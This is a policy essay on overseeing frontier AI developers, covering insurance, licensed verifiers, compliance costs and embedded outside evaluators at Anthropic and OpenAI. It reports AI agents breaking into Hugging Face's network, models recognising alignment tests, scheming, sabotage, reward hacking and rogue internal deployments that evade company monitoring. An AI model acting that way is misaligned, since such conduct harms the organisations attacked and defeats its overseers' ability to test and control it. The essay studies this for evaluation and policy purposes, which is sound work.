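A careless verifier wouldn't have much else to lose. The FRONTIER Act protects licensed verifiers, but not developers, from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that the insurer assessing the risk also pays when its assessment is wrong.

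### How an insurer would price the risk

Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $10 billion. An insurer that covers the whole loss has to charge $100 million a year, plus its own costs and profit. The developer could cut the chance to 0.6 per cent by spending $20 million a year on better containment. That would reduce the expected loss by $40 million a year, so the precaution is worth its price. Whether the developer buys it depends on how much of that $40 million it would keep.

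| The developer's position | What it gains from the precaution each year | Does it spend the $20 million? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance; could pay the full $10 billion | $40 million | Yes |
| No insurance; would go bankrupt after paying $2 billion | $8 million | No |
| Full insurance; the insurer checks and cuts the premium | $40 million | Yes |
| Full insurance; the insurer can't check | Nothing | No |
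| The insurer can't check, but the developer pays the first $6 billion | $24 million | Yes |

A government might make insurance compulsory because, without it, the bankrupt developer ignores the $8 billion of damage it could never pay for. But if insurance covers the full loss and the insurer can't check what the developer does, even a rich developer stops taking a precaution it would otherwise have paid for. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

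An insurer has to find out what its customers are doing. Before selling a policy to a frontier developer, it could inspect the test machines and refuse cover if they could connect to the internet. It could charge more for a model with wide permissions, visit during the year, and reject a claim if the developer had broken the policy's conditions. It could also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws, since both might reduce its losses.

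### When insurers make an industry safer

Insurers don't always try to prevent losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) tries to explain when they do. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has an interest in the answer, although the company did not fund the paper. He argues that insurance reduces harm only if companies were taking too little care before they were insured, and if insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard their cover creates.

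Trout gives several reasons to expect AI developers to take too little care. They are racing for market share, their founders tend to be overconfident, and much of the benefit of one company's safety research goes to its rivals. A LawAI blog post uses fire insurance to illustrate the last problem. A fire-resistant house also protects the neighbours, but its owner has no reason to pay for their safety. An insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood does have a reason, because it would have to pay for every house that burned.

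Insurance is less useful when customers already punish the company, as when users leave a chatbot that gives bad tax advice. But if a model attacks a hospital's network, the people in the hospital may never have been the developer's customers, so they have no business to withdraw. Trout expects insurers to do the most good with catastrophes like this, which ordinary policies typically exclude.

Insurers often spread the cost of harm without preventing it. Trout cites cases in which they underpriced their policies to win customers, failed to coordinate with one another, or encouraged policyholders to comply superficially and hide information. Cyber insurers learned to price the risk of attacks but did little to reduce it. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, and insurers still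 never developed the means to verify their customers' security.

For this reason, Trout recommends a narrow insurance requirement rather than a broad one that lets developers buy any policy from anyone. It would cover only catastrophes and lead to a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. It would also bar developers from using a "pure captive", an insurer owned by the one company it insures. Hadfield and Clark rely on competition to improve private reviewers, whereas Trout fears that competing insurers would cut prices and neglect safety.

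Rival companies can insure themselves through a mutual, an insurer they own together, as many of the largest American law firms do. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) discusses a proposal to make AI developers partly liable for one another's catastrophes, which could push them to form a mutual and monitor each other. Each developer would then have a financial reason to object to another's recklessness. But because the developers would own the insurer, they could agree to relax its conditions if they all wanted to move faster.

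Insurers are trying to reduce their exposure to AI. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Another insurer called the technology too much of a "black box". If private insurers won't cover catastrophes, the government could. Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory programme in which the government would cover AI disasters and charge each developer according to its risk. Officials would then have to judge how dangerous each developer was, which supporters of private review doubt they can do.

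No insurer can cover every loss. If a disaster could cost $1 trillion and the policy covers only $10 billion, the insurer has no financial reason to care about the other $990 billion. Trout points out that governments couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe either.

### Keeping verifiers but changing who picks them

Defenders of verifiers can answer the conflict-of-interest objection without turning to insurers. An agency could assign verifiers to developers at random for fixed terms and pay them from a pool funded by all the developers. A verifier could then criticise a developer without losing that developer's business. Researchers have tested a similar arrangement on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Connecticut's law requires this arrangement for AI verifiers.

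Random assignment would also remove much of the competition that regulatory markets rely on. Verifiers that don't have to win customers have less reason to cut costs or invent better tests, and each new verifier would need time to learn a developer's systems. These drawbacks may be acceptable for frontier models, where a lenient review could do far more damage than an expensive one.

Regulators can threaten to revoke verifiers' licences and still leave the market in place. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, says in a statement that verifiers should be "accountable for real-world outcomes". Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards, but the verifier can keep its licence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception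 gives verifiers a good reason to report problems. The under secretary can also order a fresh assessment to see whether it reproduces a verifier's findings, which could expose a lenient verifier before anything goes wrong.

But officials will hesitate to revoke a licence if nobody can take over the work. If one of three verifiers closed, its clients would need a replacement from a field that already can't hire enough people. Hadfield and Clark suggest limiting each verifier's share of the market, and the FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditors report every year on how many verifiers exist and how independent they are.

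Legislators could also combine the two approaches by having the insurer hire the verifier. CSIS says insurers can't check whether their customers' claimed safeguards exist, and a verifier with access to the developer's records could tell them. The insurer would want the verifier's report to be accurate, because it would have to pay for any disaster the verifier failed to foresee.

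## The case against requiring either

Some people oppose any requirement because they think regulators, verifiers and insurers would cost too much. All three also depend on somebody being able to judge whether a model is safe. Other opponents think a requirement would achieve too little. They argue that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe, so rules about culture and review would certify that developers had followed good practices without solving that problem.

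### Who objects to the cost

David Sacks, an investor who used to advise President Trump on AI, calls any new agency "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argues that models would wait a long time for approval and that America would fall behind China, which would not accept the same limits (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Sacks also accuses Anthropic of using fear to win rules that only Anthropic can easily meet.

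NetChoice (2025), a trade association for internet companies, made much the same argument to the White House about "heavy-handed, top-down mandates" and cited the EU's "stifling, paranoid" AI Act as a warning. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" that month, a few weeks before signing the White House Accord.

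Outright rejection is less common than the rhetoric suggests. Thierer, a fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, warned Congress in 2025 about the "Europeanization" of American technology policy while asking for a national framework. TechNet, which represents technology executives, responded to the FRONTIER Act by saying that the country needs a federal framework for evaluating national security risks. The trade group CCIA wants a single federal rulebook, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Even *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point. Most of these critics object to fifty sets of state rules, or to officials approving models before release. Sacks comes closer to outright rejection because he objects to any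 agency at all.

### What compliance would cost

The most specific estimate of compliance time for a frontier law comes from *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025). Rinehart used several leading language models to estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply with the RAISE bill. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. The version he gave them still required regular outside audits, which lawmakers later dropped.

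Rinehart had tried the method before, on a California rule about risk assessments, in AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*. He asked chatbots to act as compliance officers, and two of them gave cost estimates several times the official ones. He suspects the official estimates are too low. He may be right, but the gap doesn't show which estimates are wrong, and none of them comes from a company that has done the compliance work.

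There are also larger numbers, but they are for different kinds of laws. AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill* is about a bill on automated decisions so broad that a state agency feared it would cover Excel workbooks. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection based on Colorado's law, which covers businesses that use AI for decisions such as hiring.

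| Rule | Estimated cost | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE bill, June 2025 version | 1,070–2,810 hours in year one, then 280–1,600 a year | Language models that read the bill |
| California's risk assessment rule | 400–580 hours in year one (official figure: 120), then 150–240 a year (official: 18–36) | Two chatbots acting as compliance officers |
| California's automated decisions bill | $2–6 million per firm over ten years | Four language models |
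| Colorado's law, extended to the whole country | Up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP by 2030 | A projected 1 per cent fall in Colorado's productivity |

Only the first row concerns frontier developers, and the burden it shows is tiny. At a generous $500 an hour, 2,810 hours cost $1.4 million. In August 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, or about $1.4 million every 11 minutes.

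The full proposal would cost more than this. In the sample plan by Gomez and colleagues, three internal audits take 280 days, or about 2,240 hours, and paying for an outside evaluator or a regulator would be extra. Suppose the total were $50 million a year, about 35 times Rinehart's highest figure. The smallest developer under the FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties has spent $10 billion on AI over three years. Over the same period, the proposal would cost it $150 million, or 1.5 per cent of that spending. That is a noticeable expense, but it would not make a company stop building models.

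Developers might recover some of the cost of these requirements. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that documenting safety work can both make AI safer and cut costs, because a company that can prove it took care is harder to sue. They point out that American courts can already find a company negligent for following a common but careless practice. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's owners were liable for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none. Kierans and colleagues also say that strict documentation rules did not stifle innovation in aviation, but they don't measure the effect. If careful records reliably saved money, there would be less need to require them. But the savings come mainly after an accident, and a company racing its competitors may gamble that it won't have one.

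### Old methods, small firms and secrets

Rinehart's better argument is that the hours could go into a method developers are already leaving behind. Developers increasingly rely on filters, human oversight and live monitoring outside the model, and a law built around testing the model could tie them to that older approach. An analysis of SB 53 by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reports that critics similarly say the evidence is too thin to justify regulation and that early safeguards could stifle innovation. Rinehart's argument is a good reason not to write a particular test into law, but it has less force against a rule that makes a developer write and revise its own plan.

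He also asks why a company whose safeguards work should keep records for five years, and why one that passes an audit must separately show that releasing the model is reasonable. But nobody can be sure at the time that the safeguards work, and if they fail, investigators will need the old logs. An auditor can also confirm that a company followed its procedures without judging whether the release is reasonable.

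More fundamentally, Rinehart argues that the danger lies in access to a weapon's ingredients, so the law should control those instead of the models. That may be right for chemical weapons, but the models that broke into other organisations' networks in 2026 needed no physical ingredients.

The complaint that regulation hurts small firms depends almost entirely on which firms it covers. Fortune's *America’s AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) argues that the big technology companies have compliance departments larger than entire start-ups, and so gain from rules meant to restrain them. A start-up that sells hiring software in twenty states could well suffer this way. But a law limited to companies that have spent $10 billion on AI would exempt that start-up and burden its largest suppliers instead. In August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised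 him on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, Amodei similarly said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and favour smaller ones.

Legislators can still get the boundary wrong. Rinehart notes that the RAISE bill also covered other models built on top of the frontier ones, which could indirectly bring in small companies. Sacks is also right to be suspicious of Anthropic's drafting. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that a bill Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law, and that a critic, Nathan Calvin, thought it set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model. But if this is capture, it would leave all the large developers more lightly regulated, and so would Sacks's remedy of having no agency.

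Limiting the law to a few of the largest companies doesn't address the risk of stolen secrets, since those companies have the most to steal. NetChoice's policy director, Patrick Hedger, told the Washington Examiner that audits and data-sharing could put trade secrets and private records at risk. A dozen reviewers add little to the danger at a company where thousands of employees already have some access. The risk is greater when a verifier works for two rivals, or a government office holds unredacted files from every company, because a single theft would expose more than one company. Legislators could reduce this risk by having reviewers read sensitive material on the developer's own machines, though this would be less convenient.

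### Delay and China

Delay costs far more than paperwork. Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's $65 billion of annual revenue by a tenth. Holding it back for a month would postpone about $540 million of sales, nearly 400 times the $1.4 million for Rinehart's 2,810 hours. Customers would also lose a month of the model's benefits, and if it helps researchers cure a disease, some patients could die or suffer lasting harm because the cure came later.

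However, developers faced long delays in 2026 without any such law. On 12 June the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both models off for everyone because it saw no other way to comply. Fable was unavailable for weeks. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 after a reported request from the White House. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, complains that nobody knows what made these models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

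Juan Londoño expects any agency with power over releases to be captured, or to punish companies that the president dislikes. He still thinks formal licensing would be more predictable than what happened in June, and he wants Congress to set clear limits by statute. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, a post in the newsletter Out of Control, reaches a similar view. Its writers had warned against licensing, but they fear that unexplained bans will make companies "slow-walk new models", and they also want a statute with clear standards. These opponents of heavy regulation have concluded that having no rules did not keep the government out. States are intervening too. Florida is trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

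Accidents also cause delay. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, and some of its largest runs were still on hold in mid-August. Reviewing the test network beforehand might have taken less time.

Kahn replies to Sacks that China already has stricter rules than America on labelling AI content, but this is beside the point because labelling rules don't delay training. The Fortune article concedes that China doesn't regulate lightly and says that Chinese companies benefit from having one set of rules, which is an argument for a federal law. Amodei has a better answer, which Mowshowitz summarises as saying that America has other ways to slow China down and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. The lead is enough only while it is longer than the delay those precautions cause. Reviewers who work alongside the engineers need not add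 much delay, but an understaffed office that must approve every model could add months, creating the kind of queue Sacks describes.

### Careful work on an unsolved problem

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, disputes what he calls "the operational excellence theory of alignment", though he doesn't think the requirements are too burdensome. The theory is that a well-run, moderately cautious company can achieve alignment, meaning it can get an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. Amodei writes of the risks in his November essay that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for it.

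He accepts part of it, agreeing that careless developers can make the risks much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. His doubt concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In October he called Anthropic's safety culture "relatively strong" but still inadequate. Mowshowitz (2026) went further in *AI #197*, writing that if people can't find a good plan for even an aligned superintelligence, and have no reason to think they could align one, it would be "kind of insane to keep trying" to build it.

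According to Calvin's list of complaints, which Mowshowitz reprints, Anthropic told Congress that the break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals, then later backed away from that account. If a misconfiguration was the whole problem, better engineering can fix it, and a reviewer can confirm that the network connection is closed. If the models were also too willing to attack a real system, closing the connection would not make them less willing. Engineers can calculate the load at which a wing will break, but nobody has a comparable calculation for whether a model more capable than its makers will do as they ask.

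People inside the companies share some of this worry. An Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub (2025) wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current models are pretty well aligned, but that he is still very worried about future ones. Chivers (2026) reported in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* that another Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, warning that the industry had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes" of its rush to superintelligence.

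Some researchers conclude that the work should stop. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, asks only that the US government support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research.

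### Whether a certificate could do harm

None of this is much of a reason to abolish review, and most of these people don't treat it as one. In September 2026, the Future of Life Institute also signed a letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), that describes the risks as "plausibly existential" and includes mandatory independent audits in its minimum demands. Mowshowitz wants states to stay free to pass their own safety laws. A ban would also need inspectors to check that nobody was secretly training a forbidden model.

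A stronger version of the objection is that safety certificates could increase the total risk by encouraging people to take more chances. Suppose, with invented figures, that careless work carries a 4 per cent risk of catastrophe and the unsolved problem adds another 6. Review halves the risk from carelessness, so the total falls from 10 per cent to 8. But if governments and investors see the certificates and let companies build more capable models sooner, the risk from the unsolved problem might rise to 9 per cent, for a total of 11. In this example, review increases the total risk if it raises the risk from the unsolved problem by more than a third.

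Nobody has measured this effect for AI, but Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear power in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. It found that serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance procedures, while officials and companies overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge". Something milder could happen even with a careful evaluator. Mowshowitz reports that METR questioned the methodology of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low. A hurried minister could easily remember only that the risk was low, and assume the same of the next model.

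Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings expire, which would limit the damage. The legal standard for deciding without enough evidence matters more. If a developer may proceed only after showing that its model is safe, and nobody knows how to show that for a superintelligence, an honest reviewer has to refuse, and the requirement becomes the halt that Hinton and Bengio asked for. Under the FRONTIER Act's looser test, which weighs benefits against risk, a reviewer who expected great benefits could approve a model that nobody knew how to control.

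## Can outsiders learn enough without working inside?

An outside reviewer who approves or refuses a model needs to know how the developer trained it and how staff have been using it. Until recently most evaluators knew little about either. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that developers often gave evaluators only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo, which tests whether models scheme (pursue hidden aims against their developers' wishes), argues that tests done this way come too late and reveal too little.

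METR's work roughly tests that argument. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR went from reading Anthropic's documents to working in its offices, and published findings at each stage.

### What a test before release can miss

Some of the worst things a model could do would happen inside the company, long before release. Apollo's examples include a model starting a rogue deployment, which is a set of AI agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, and a model tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every copy of a model and what staff do when one behaves alarmingly.

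Apollo also worries about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A deceptive model with this ability could behave well during the test and differently afterwards. Apollo Research (2026) concluded in May that evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings.

Apollo's main example is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Apollo points out that this happened much earlier in development than outsiders usually test a model. Even an excellent test of the final version would have come too late to prevent it.

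The example is convincing about timing, but it doesn't show that an evaluator inside OpenAI would have seen the danger. METR's investigation can't settle this, because METR had agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training. Apollo was also preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the argument, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could feasibly learn, but thinks outsiders can compensate by specialising. A developer doesn't need experts on scheming to build a good product, so one outside team could develop that expertise and use it at several companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several leading developers founded, accepts that outsiders bring independence and fresh perspectives, but says their assessments can't replace a company's internal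 safety work.

### Reading the company's documents

METR's early reviews relied on documents and conversations. In 2025 Anthropic argued in a report that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 carried a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes by itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR assessed the argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

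Anthropic let METR read the unredacted report, an internal team's draft review of it, and sample data from earlier safety tests. METR then questioned Anthropic in writing and in interviews with key employees. It asked, for example, how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. It also sent a checklist of assumptions it expected its conclusion to depend on. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers.

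Anthropic chose what to cut from the public version of its report and asked METR to comment publicly on those choices. METR thought the cuts were fairly small and reasonable. The only cuts that affected METR's own assessment were details about how much the computing used for Opus 4 had grown and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4.

Anthropic improved its report in response to METR's review. A draft of the review listed 6 significant problems and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 and 9. METR still suspected that Opus 4 could do a lot of simple misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would miss, but it agreed that the risk was low, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

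In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again from an unredacted copy. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it thought the model might have recognised some of Anthropic's alignment tests, and it noted mild misbehaviour that those tests had missed. METR was confident partly because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that a reviewer deciding whether to allow a release would not have.

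METR published two versions of this review, one of the report Anthropic first sent it and one of the revised report, and recommended reading the first version. Anyone can therefore see which weaknesses METR found before Anthropic had a chance to correct them.

METR's May 2026 review was more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a less capable model automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. It judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence.

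METR accepted the conclusion anyway because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The lack of reports is rather weak evidence, since a company that had automated its research might not announce it.

This time, Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions. According to the updated review, the report relied substantially on internal evidence the public could not see. METR had received some of this evidence through other projects, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

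METR found weak reasoning and a counting error without working inside Anthropic. But Anthropic wrote the argument METR was reviewing and assembled most of the evidence for it, which makes it hard for a reviewer to notice what is missing.

### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examined whether AI agents working inside a developer could start a rogue deployment. METR chose the question itself and studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's raw written reasoning, and supplied confidential information about how staff used and monitored AI.

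METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The agents lacked the means to make these deployments highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring, though METR expected this to change substantially within months. An evaluator testing one company's finished model could not have reached these conclusions, because they depend on how several companies use their unreleased models.

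METR first wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved the confidential facts that METR could publish. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes after reading their comments. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish at all.

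The companies kept another kind of veto, however. Until a company approved the release of any confidential information, it could withdraw from the project for any reason, and METR would not tell the public. A company could apparently read METR's private report about it, dislike the findings and leave, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company did so.

Companies could also remove or anonymise confidential details. METR mentioned these changes only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgement it admits was subjective. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR says its need for good working relationships with companies influenced the terms of the project and smaller decisions during it.

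These compromises probably had little effect on the report's general conclusion, which was unflattering. They did more to weaken comparisons between the companies, which METR deliberately tried not to encourage. A regulator would want to know which of the four had the weakest safeguards, but the public report was not designed to show that.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next major assessment covered one company in more depth. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is around 140 person-days of work.

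Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing, headcount and staff use of AI, along with test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but that METR got more than it had expected. METR could not try the unreleased models and did not ask to.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The best public evidence for this comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR's main estimate is that these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

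| What METR measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's scores since October 2025, compared with earlier growth | 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same comparison under alternative methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The comparison with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement about Anthropic | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
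| Staff's opinion of how much faster the best internal model made their own work | About 12 times |

The confidence interval looks more reassuring than it should because it covers uncertainty about each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. At 1.1 times the old rate, Anthropic would hardly have accelerated, while at 2.9 times it would be making almost three years of progress in one. METR gave little weight to the figure of 12, which came from informal emoji polls of staff. An engineer who writes code twelve times faster may still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

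METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

METR needed Anthropic's internal data to reach these conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the scores of unreleased models make it hard to believe that Anthropic made one large jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise kept to its old pace. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. If so, the evaluators changed their minds after seeing the internal evidence, which is a good sign that they learned something new.

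During the same period, METR also tested a model in the older way. METR (2026) had ten business days to run five sets of tasks on Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, half the time the EU Code recommends. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. Anthropic had no such power over the conclusions of the embedded assessment.

### What Anthropic had written privately

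METR could read Anthropic's private documents and so compare them with the company's public statements. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated that description for investors.

Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

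Anthropic's public statement may still have been true. If a company's progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. But the wording suggested that Anthropic had ruled out a factor of 2 when it had not.

Anthropic has an early warning threshold for risks from automated R&D. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed that threshold. METR's reviewers had read the private report and other confidential data, which outsiders could not use to check Anthropic's position.

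### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment. METR had the right to tell readers about any redactions and say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This is a serious reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would add to the danger METR was studying. But the same information is worth a lot of money to Anthropic, and an outsider can't tell how much of the missing material the company would have released if it had no competitors.

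Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR reported Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it. Brinsa quotes METR's warning that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

METR found no clear bottleneck that would keep Anthropic's research from speeding up further. Governments would want to know how solid this finding is, because it affects how long they have to prepare. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

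Anthropic announced wider access for METR on 15 October, after nine of the eleven weeks had passed. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". According to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment, office space and nearly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic can't veto publication of their analysis, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

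The new terms therefore let METR see more, but they don't guarantee that readers will see more. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Evaluators would struggle to offer repeatable tests if a developer redacted the data behind those tests.

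### OpenAI's four assessors

After Anthropic promised employee-like access, Sam Altman pledged on 12 September 2026 that OpenAI would do the same. Two months later, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a nonprofit that builds tools for studying AI behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that studies models' internal workings.

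Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and dispute resolution.

Six Apollo Research staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, under the terms in Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether models try to undermine the methods people use to align or control them or their successors. This includes whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether someone reading a model's reasoning could detect it. Apollo can therefore study training, which METR could not do in the Hugging Face investigation.

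Transluce's pilot is shorter and narrower. The nonprofit says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. They will judge how well these tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its trainers wanted. Poor tests would cast doubt on many of OpenAI's other safety claims. But Transluce has agreed to assess only the tests that OpenAI runs after training, not the company's safety practices in general.

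Critics say the pilot gives less access than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes it as apparently much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners and is glad that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but he says the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge, which looks to him like a retreat. He hopes the pilot will be a step towards full access.

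OpenAI has a good case under the accord, which leaves open what an outside evaluator may see, but a weaker one under the pledge. "Employee level" is a vague standard, since employees of AI companies can't usually see everything either. Even so, an employee who hears something worrying at lunch can often open a few files and ask around. An assessor with a fixed scope may have to ask OpenAI for permission to investigate, which would reveal what the assessor suspects.

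OpenAI's pilot is better than the Frontier Risk Report in one respect. OpenAI has named its assessors, and Apollo and Transluce have announced what they will study and for how long, so people would notice if either never published a report. Apollo also insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, so it can tell readers if OpenAI kept it away from something important. Its pilot will run until at least March 2027, so it is too early to say whether the limits on scope will matter much.

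### Who else may read the evidence

METR could find a miscounted survey answer by reviewing documents, but it needed internal data to learn that Anthropic's unreleased models were improving faster than the public ones suggested, and the private risk report to learn how close Anthropic's own estimate was to 2. Apollo is therefore largely right that outsiders can't learn enough about training and internal use by testing a finished model. But outsiders don't always need to work inside the company. The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report gave METR useful access without doing everything Anthropic later did.

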